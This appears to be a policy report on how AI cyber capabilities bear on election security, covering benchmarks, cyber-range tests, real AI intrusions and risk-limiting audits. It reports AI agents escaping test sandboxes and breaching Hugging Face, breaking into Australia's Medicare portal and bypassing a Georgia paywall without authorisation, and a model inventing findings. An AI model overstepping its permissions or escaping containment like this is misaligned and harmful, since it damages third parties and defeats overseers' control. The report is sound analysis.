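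Both accounts may be right. Curl is among the most heavily examined programs, and other AI tools had already searched it, so there may have been little left to find. Few outsiders have examined voting software, and those who did usually found serious flaws quickly. A capable model with a copy of voting software would probably get a result more like Mozilla's than curl's, although nobody has published a test of this.

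flyingpenguin (2026), a security blog that is highly critical of Anthropic, argues that one of the model's best-known finds was a feat of memory. The flaw was in the operating system FreeBSD, and programmers had fixed it in shared code in 2007 without applying the fix everywhere. The blog also reports that eight out of eight open-weight models could detect the same flaw, one of them at a cost of 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Confirming a flaw that others have already described is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Still, if cheap models can do even part of this work, limiting access to Mythos protects election offices less than Anthropic hoped.

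### How much AI helps people

Trials with human participants are much rarer than benchmarks. Meta's 2024 trial found no significant improvement when people used Llama 3 405b. That model is far weaker than current ones, so the result is little evidence of how much AI helps people in 2026. *Beyond Automation* tested a modern coding agent, but it had only 20 people in each group, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

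Companies have also given their own estimates for experts. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in less than three weeks, which would be a speed-up of at least 17 times. However, Palo Alto Networks had no comparison group, and it was describing searches of software with permission and full access, which an intruder in a county network would not have.

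The best election-related evidence on novices is still Springer's work on Georgia's ballot records, which also had no comparison group. AI could well help novices more than experts, but nobody has measured that help on anything resembling an election system.

### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the world's official records had gained more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has not yet risen and remains near 1.4 percent.

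If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 percent, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. The final figure could be higher, because the count includes only attacks that someone noticed and attackers may not have tried many of the newest flaws yet. But attackers never use most recorded flaws, perhaps because they are hard to reach or offer little reward. An election office with few staff would do better to repair the exploited flaws quickly than to treat all 100,000 as equally urgent.

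Repair is lagging behind discovery. In June, flyingpenguin counted 23,019 flaws reported by Mythos, of which people had verified 1,752 and shown fixes for 75. By November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, according to a critical VulnCheck review described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Fixed flaws made up only about 4 percent of that later total. The ledger may not yet show some repairs, but someone still has to confirm each report, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and users then have to install it.

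Keeping software up to date seems to help against capable models. In April outside testers challenged Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. The model found no new way out of a properly set up, fully updated sandbox. This protection may not last. In September Anthropic disclosed that a testing partner had seen Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a different sandbox to read files outside it.

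### What carries over to election software

Election systems contain much ordinary software. Registration databases and results websites typically run on the same database programs and web servers that businesses use. Electronic pollbooks mostly run standard operating systems. An election management system is usually a set of Windows computers running a commercial database and the manufacturer's own programs. Scanners and ballot-marking devices also run the manufacturer's programs, often on a general-purpose operating system such as Linux or Android.

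All of these components have the flaws that AI models find in the shared software, and they can also receive the fixes. A state can repair a public website within days, but updating certified equipment takes much longer, so its known flaws may be easier to exploit for some time after they are discovered. Glasswing may therefore make a registration website safer while temporarily increasing the danger to an election management system that nobody has updated.

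Most of the scores in the table come from open-source software, but election vendors do not publish the source code of their own programs. Someone who steals a copy of voting software normally gets the compiled version, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Anthropic says that attackers more commonly search compiled programs for flaws, and its safeguards for Fable 5.1 block such searches while allowing searches of source code. It also reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in closed-source products, so keeping source code secret is at best a partial defence. The benchmark scores do not show how much this secrecy slows a model down.

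CVE-Bench comes closer to the public side of an election system. It consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and a model succeeds if it achieves any of eight harmful results, such as reading files or gaining extra privileges. OpenAI runs 34 of them without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw. An attacker targeting an online voter registration portal would face much the same task. Even in this benchmark, though, the tester guarantees that the model can reach an exploitable flaw.

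Hardly any of these tests involve a defender. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence, and it scores how well a model writes rules for detecting attacks. In the others, a model can crash a program hundreds of times without penalty, but doing so on a county's server could alert anyone reading the logs.

The tests also end once the exploit succeeds, which is when an election official's work would begin. In ExploitGym, a model succeeds by reading a secret file. On a registration server that could be the whole harm, but on a ballot scanner it would achieve almost nothing, because the attacker would still have to change the count and get past any check of the paper ballots.

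## Tests of whole intrusions in simulated networks

An intruder who takes over one program has usually reached only one machine, and often not the one they want. A cyber range is a simulated network that tests the whole intrusion. The agent has to find out what is on the network, get into a first machine, and use what it learns there to reach others.

If the designers know the route in advance, they can divide it into steps that software can check. They also set a budget of hours, actions or computation (usually counted in tokens).

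The share of attempts that an agent finishes can rise much faster than the average number of steps it completes. Suppose a range has 32 steps and an agent completes each one with probability q, independently of the others. It finishes the range with probability q^32. If q is 0.963, the agent finishes about 30 percent of its attempts, and if q is 0.984, it finishes about 60 percent. An improvement of two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. (Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so this is only a rough picture.)

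### The first two British ranges

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

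AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first full solution, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Comparisons with older models are less reliable because AISI gave several only five attempts at the full budget and never tested the oldest, such as GPT-4o, beyond 10 million tokens.

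AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. These samples are too small to rank the models with confidence. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, so chance alone could explain the gap.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it proved harder. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it. The model got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished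 the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither range had defenders, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. AISI concluded only from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

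Zero Energy has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. This removes one of the main doubts about earlier tests, which was that the agent could count on a solution existing.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 74 percent.

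| Range | Defences | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | None | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, 7 steps | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
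| Zero Energy, no planted route | Automated only | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Automated only | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Automated only | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer model was also much cheaper to run. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The time reported in headlines, 5 hours and 18 minutes, was for the fastest single run. AISI did not publish a time for human attackers. Some news coverage compared the fastest run with the five months AISI had spent building the range, which is a different task from breaking into it.

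AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way to from outside, though they still had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can break in from the internet and much stronger evidence about what it can do once inside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

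Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The missing updates matter less for elections, since offices that freeze their software before a vote may be just as far behind. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the leftovers that build up in an old network. Those leftovers would give an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

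AISI ran all these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nevertheless warns that progress in AI models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### Other evaluators

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) built eight ranges with a total of 156 machines and published the setups so that others could repeat the tests. Only 43 of the machines are on a route the agent can follow, and the other 113 are decoys. The agent had 500 actions and two hours for each range, and its score was the share of targets it took over.

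GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7 percent over three runs, and the other five systems scored between 5.7 and 15.0 percent. The best agents took over nearly everything in some simulated networks but never got past the first machine in others. They wasted many actions on machines with nothing to exploit. They also tended not to search a captured machine carefully for information that would have led them to the next one. An experienced human tester would do this search almost automatically.

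These scores are not directly comparable with AISI's much higher ones because the two studies measured different things. GPT-5.5 could use up to 100 million tokens in The Last Ones, whereas it averaged about 37 million in the Fudan ranges before it stopped or ran out of time. The Fudan study also predates the Astra models, and its conclusion that AI systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish is out of date for networks like Zero Energy.

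The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works with AISI on some evaluations. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with other models on ExploitBench, which measures only one part of an intrusion.

Developers also run ranges. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds security agents, reported in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* in October 2025 that its own model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved half of a set of range exercises. The company has an interest in how its model compares with Anthropic's, but the scores are consistent with AISI's finding that no model could finish The Last Ones at that time.

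OpenAI placed both of its GPT-6.2 models at its Critical level for cybersecurity, as it had with GPT-6 Astra. AISI says the Zero Energy results support the rating for the two Astra models. An outside test is useful because a developer that rates its own model also chooses the tests.

### Defended and undefended ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much defenders matter by running an AI attacker through the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders tightened the machines' security settings, watched for intrusions and responded to them during the attack.

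The defenders greatly reduced the attacker's success in most cases. On one network of 6 machines and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed but none against the best defence. In a military intelligence exercise, it went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. The defence was less effective on a simulated company network, where it reduced the number of captured machines by 45 percent and made the attacker three times slower.

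But when a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker still took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it then failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. Similarly, an alert is of little help to an election office if nobody on the staff has the skill or authority to act on it.

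These figures probably overstate what most election offices could expect. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents and so benefits from evidence that they work well. In one setup, the defending agent had full control of every machine in the network, which an election office might reasonably refuse. The defenders also fixed weaknesses before the attacker reached them, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from monitoring and response rather than ordinary repairs that an office could make without AI.

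The Fudan ranges give some idea of how visible AI attackers are. A few included antivirus software, decoys that reveal an intruder, or an AI agent acting as a defender. When antivirus software removed an agent's tools, the agent could often change them and carry on. But the agents repeatedly touched the decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. A team that read those logs would have had a good chance of catching the agents.

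Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. Both Astra models got through every time, so automated protection alone is not enough against the strongest models, at least in a network of this kind. The test could not show whether a competent team would have noticed them. AISI said in April that it wanted to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. The best measurements of how much defenders help therefore come from tests with attackers much weaker than the Astra models. Defenders could help less against current models, or more if they use the same models themselves.

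### Budgets and tools

A model's score on a range depends on its budget and tools. In The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens for its single-skill tasks, which keeps the results comparable over time but, it acknowledges, understates what the models can do. AISI also cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

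In the Fudan study, GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7 to 46.3 percent when the researchers told the agents how the network was laid out and which weaknesses it had. An attacker who has studied an office for months or has help from an insider would have a similar advantage. GPT-5.5's score without hints rises almost as much, to 43.9 percent, if a target counts as compromised when at least one of three runs succeeds.

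Cost is unlikely to hold back a serious attacker. The roughly $250,000 that Minnesota expected to spend on penetration tests would pay for well over a thousand typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, although human testers also do other work for that money, such as explaining how to fix what they find. An attacker would have more trouble getting a model that capable without its safeguards.

AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. Better software around the models, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is a serious gap for elections because a foreign intelligence service would probably have skilled people working alongside its agents.

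Safety rules can also make a range less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, but in a few of its 122 runs of seven models on an old range and a new one, agents used that access to act against real systems. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The models had no internet access in Zero Energy, which may have made the task harder for them than for a real attacker. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do.

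### How closely a range resembles an election office

The Last Ones is a reasonable stand-in for part of a state or county election office. Such an office has staff computers, shared accounts and servers on an ordinary network, with a registration database behind them. In the range, the agent tries to take data from a protected internal database, which is close to what intruders did in Illinois in 2016. The agent also starts where an attacker might be after an employee has fallen for a phishing email.

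Tests without defenders are still informative about election offices that are slow to detect intrusions. Illinois officials took almost three weeks to notice their intruders, and Britain's Electoral Commission took 14 months. An agent that needs 15 hours, or even 43, could finish long before anyone noticed. For offices with continuous monitoring, scores from undefended networks probably overstate the risk.

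Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and a small county office with one or two technical staff is unlikely to match it. If a model can take control of Zero Energy without a planted route, it could probably do the same in many weaker networks. The comparison is less certain for large state systems, which may rely on cloud services and outside suppliers that the range leaves out. It is also less certain for offices with old software. Arizona's election office described some of its own systems as fragile and decades old, and no AISI range includes anything like them.

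Even a close match at this stage covers only theft or control of the network. An intruder who controls a registration database could alter it, but a range has no backups to restore, no voters to complain and no provisional ballots.

The ranges are a much poorer model of vote counting. In The Last Ones, a network route always leads to the goal, but election offices mostly keep counting equipment off their general networks, so an agent that had taken over the whole office network would still need a person to carry a file across. The ranges also have no tamper-evident seals and no rule that two people from different parties must be present when someone opens a machine. A higher score is therefore not evidence that an agent is more likely to get past these safeguards.

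Cooling Tower is somewhat closer to an attack on an election system, because the agent has to get through an office network to reach specialised equipment. An election management system is in roughly the same position as that equipment when staff have connected it to a county network by mistake. But industrial equipment often takes commands over a network, and a ballot scanner with no network connection cannot.

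An election also has a fixed date. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours is longer than the polls stay open in most places, so an attack that began on the morning of Election Day would usually come too late to affect voting. Attackers can begin months earlier, but they would then have to keep their access undetected until it was useful, and a range that ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal does not test this. Causing only an outage is easier, because reaching a few important machines at the right moment may be enough.

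Published research on cyber ranges includes no obvious example modelled on an election office. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) lists ranges for power grids, industrial plants and ships. *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026) describes a simulated solar power plant in a fictional city. None of the AISI, Fudan or Alias Robotics studies describes a network with a registration database, pollbooks or an election management system. An election range may still exist, because governments and companies often keep their ranges private.

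The nearest public equivalents do not test an intrusion into the network of a working election office. In the 2023 pilot at MITRE's election laboratory, researchers examined individual pieces of new equipment. CISA has also held national exercises since 2018 in which election officials talk through an imagined incident and decide how they would respond. These exercises can reveal gaps in an office's plans, but they cannot show how far an AI agent would get because nobody attacks a computer.

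## Intrusions by AI agents outside the laboratory

AI agents have broken into real networks since at least 2025, sometimes because a person told them to and sometimes while working on an unrelated task. No public report describes an agent changing a voter registration database or a vote count. Two cases involve election bodies. One is a disputed theft of voter records in Mexico. In the other, an agent in Georgia collected election statistics without permission.

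### Agents that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that attackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

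That percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the logs or explain how it counted. If it counted individual actions, the figure mostly reflects how fast an agent works, and a few human decisions may have mattered more than thousands of automated actions. If it measured working time, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers complained that the report contained no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let outsiders check its claims. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful, but it disclosed some unflattering details, such as that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its work.

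The percentage is one company's estimate for one campaign, but even a much lower figure would matter for elections, because a shortage of skilled people has probably limited how many American election offices a hostile group could attack at once. Later cases make the basic story easier to believe. For example, Claims Journal (2026) reports Amazon's finding that a small group of hackers used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries.

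The Mexican case involves an election authority directly. The security company Gambit Security says attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine government bodies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes the attackers as a small group, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes one person who combined manual work with AI automation. The stolen data totaled 150 gigabytes and included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as some voter records.

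Gambit names the National Electoral Institute, which keeps Mexico's voter list, among the victims. SOCRadar, a security vendor, says the attackers stole about 13,800 voter card records from the institute and could have reached tens of millions. The institute and the federal tax authority both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. If Gambit is right, the theft resembles earlier thefts of voter data by human hackers. These accounts include no allegation that the attackers altered the voter list.

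### Agents that broke in during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, were working on cybersecurity tests that included ExploitGym. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI's staff set up the tests, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, so the agents carried out essentially the whole intrusion themselves.

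The agents took administrator control of parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 logged events and rebuilt the affected machines. It found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This was well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI had received an internal alert on June 27 but decided it did not need to stop the work. It connected its tests to the breach only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed passwords and keys, according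 to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A developer can miss such a breach even when it starts in its own test environment, so election offices can't count on developers to warn them promptly.

Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

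AISI contained the incident in its own range tests much faster, in about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. AISI's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

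### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data.

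OpenAI found the incident by August 12 while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

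The government therefore learned of the breach 83 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. If an agent had broken into an American election office on August 12 and the developer had taken as long to report it, the office would have learned of it on Election Day.

The Medicare case is the confirmed case most similar to an attack on a voter registration portal. Both involve a public government website that takes requests from strangers and passes them to a server holding nonpublic material. The 2016 intruders in Illinois reached the state's registration database through such a website. The Medicare agent also needed no stolen password or insider help.

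Unlike a voter registration portal, the Medicare portal produces statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. A registration portal has to connect to records of individual voters, and many also accept changes to them, so a similar flaw there could expose or alter personal data. The agent did create a small test file on the Medicare server, which shows that it could do more than read, but this does not show that it could have changed official records.

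Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, but qualified this with "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). That assurance comes mainly from OpenAI's own review. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised.

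| Case | Target | Agent's share of the work | What people did | Outcome | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 companies and agencies | 80 to 90%, by Anthropic's estimate | Chose targets, approved key steps | A handful of intrusions | Anthropic |
| Mexico, 2025–26 | Nine government bodies | Substantial, not precisely known | Directed the attack and did some of it by hand | 150 gigabytes stolen; electoral institute denies a breach | Gambit Security reported it |
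| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Government statistics site | Essentially all | Asked for research on medical spending | Non-public files read | OpenAI, about two months later |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI company | Essentially all | Set up cybersecurity tests | Control of some internal systems | Hugging Face, before OpenAI |

### Georgia's election data

The other case involving an election body was much milder. An Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project that needed public data. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that the model, without being asked, requested an access token for a Georgia state dashboard and took aggregate counts that normally require a fee. Anthropic said the model did not reach the registration system, obtain any individual voter's record or change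 anything.

*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) quotes a spokesman for Georgia's secretary of state as saying there had been "no data breach, hack or unlawful or harmful tampering". This fairly describes the effect on the election, since anyone could have bought the same data, but it omits that the agent bypassed a restriction without authorisation. The case is poor evidence that an agent could break into a registration database, but it shows how an ordinary research task can lead an agent to an election office's website.

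The news came out on October 25, nine days before the midterms. Anthropic had told Georgia and the White House weeks earlier, and a source told Curi and Isenstadt that federal officials had urged Georgia to disclose it sooner.

Wickert and Groves connect the case to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of incident without naming the organisations. In one kind, Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the incidents involved federal, state or local government sites, but Anthropic does not link the forms to elections. An unwanted submission could matter on a voter registration site, because it can start a change to a voter's record without a break-in.

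### Directed and unintended intrusions

In *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), lawyers at Lewis Silkin distinguish attacks in which people use AI from incidents that an AI agent causes on its own. The distinction matters for elections because the two threats differ in target, timing and likely harm.

An attacker who directs an agent at an election office can choose the most damaging target, wait until just before the election and try to stay hidden. Cyber ranges are a reasonable test of the skill such an attack requires, because the tester also gives the agent a target and a goal. They don't measure how many people want to attack an election, or whether those people can get a capable model without safeguards.

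An agent pursuing a goal other than attacking an election would try to access whichever systems help it reach that goal. One that is researching turnout may try to get past a restriction on a state's data site, but it has no obvious reason to access a ballot scanner. It would reach a website in the last week before an election only by chance. The likely harms are exposed data, an outage, or a false alarm about a foreign attack.

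Skill tests are a poor guide to this second threat, which depends heavily on how often agents overstep their instructions. If agents carried out a billion tasks and one in 100 million ended in an intrusion, we would expect ten intrusions. That rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one for ordinary use. A test would have to give agents many everyday tasks, such as finding statistics, and record how often they overstep their instructions. Cyber ranges can't measure this because their tasks require agents to break in.

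The unintended cases are also evidence about directed attacks, because an agent that breaks into a company nobody asked it to attack could presumably do at least as well if an attacker directed it. According to Axios, OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately deploy groups of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident in the near future.

Election offices may also need different plans for the two kinds of incident. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but not incidents like the Medicare breach. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they were slow to consider its wider implications. An American election office might make the opposite mistake and treat a stray research agent as a foreign attack,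 when voters are already anxious about the result.

### Attacks that developers cannot see

Nearly all the detail about these cases comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can read what their own models did. PM&C notes that developers have the best view of their models' behaviour. The two companies' published reviews of unintended intrusions mostly cover tests, training and internal use, so they do not show how often customers' agents cause such intrusions.

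Developers can see almost nothing of how other people use open-weight models on their own computers. When Hugging Face investigated its breach, it analysed the logs with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware to avoid sending the stolen passwords in them outside the company. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware gets the same privacy. The victim's logs may reveal a break-in, but it can be hard to tell from them whether a person or an agent carried it out, and harder still to identify the model.

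The public cases are therefore a minimum, and they overrepresent companies that looked for intrusions and published what they found. The lack of a confirmed AI intrusion into a voter registration database is only weak evidence that none has happened, especially now that election offices share less information about attacks. Some of the unnamed victims in the FBI's December warning may be such cases.

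Mandatory reporting would fill part of the gap. In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them created no new duty. Even a strict reporting rule for developers would not reveal attacks run on open-weight models. To detect those, an election office depends on its own logs and on someone with time to read them.

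## What a risk-limiting audit guarantees

An election office can miss an intruder and still discover that the reported winner is wrong, because the paper ballots are a separate record of the votes. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of those ballots by hand. If the sample doesn't give strong enough evidence for the reported winner, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the result. Statisticians can prove how reliable this procedure is, but the proof holds only if officials meet its conditions.

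### Software independence

The case for such audits starts with how hard it is to check voting software. Two swapped characters in the code can produce a wrong count, and testers cannot realistically find every such mistake. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, therefore proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

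Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, explains the definition by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software in a voting system. If the adversary can change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test because its electronic record is the only one. A scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can compare its totals with the paper. This adversary has more power over the software than any capability test has shown an AI agent to have, so a system that passes should also withstand a very capable agent that attacks only its software.

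Rivest and Wack distinguish between weak software independence, which lets people detect a wrong outcome but may require them to rerun the election, and strong software independence, which also lets them correct the outcome from the existing records. The difference may be purely legal. The same printed record gives strong independence if the law accepts it as the official ballot, but weak independence if officials may use it only to show that something went wrong.

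Testing the machines is a poor substitute for an audit. In parallel testing, staff cast practice votes on some machines to check whether the votes are counted correctly. This may reveal a fault without showing whether it affected the outcome, and malicious software might detect the test and count correctly while it lasts. Rivest and Wack also doubt that parallel testing would have revealed the fault in a voting system that lost 4,400 votes. Officials expected the system to hold 10,000 votes, but it held only 3,000, and they had to rerun part of the election.

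Software independence describes what the equipment makes possible, so a scanner system has it even if nobody audits the paper. Other equipment in the same polling place may lack it. Rivest gives the example of an electronic pollbook that makes no paper record as each voter checks in. Officials have to trust its software for the number of people who voted, and checking the ballots cannot fully make up for that.

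### The exact guarantee

Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced risk-limiting audits in 2008. If the reported winner did not really win, such an audit is guaranteed to have at least a 1 − α chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result, where α is the risk limit. At a risk limit of 5 percent, officials would correct a wrong outcome at least 95 percent of the time.

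The guarantee holds only if the paper record is complete and trustworthy. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) defines a trustworthy record as one in which a full hand count would show the true winner. "Outcome" here means who won. Vote totals are almost never exactly right, and an audit can properly confirm a winner whose total is off by a few hundred votes.

The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong reported outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) distinguishes this from the chance that the final result is wrong, which people sometimes confuse it with. If one reported outcome in 1,000 is wrong, audits with a 5 percent risk limit would leave at most 5 percent of those wrong outcomes uncorrected, so at most one contest in 20,000 would end with the wrong winner.

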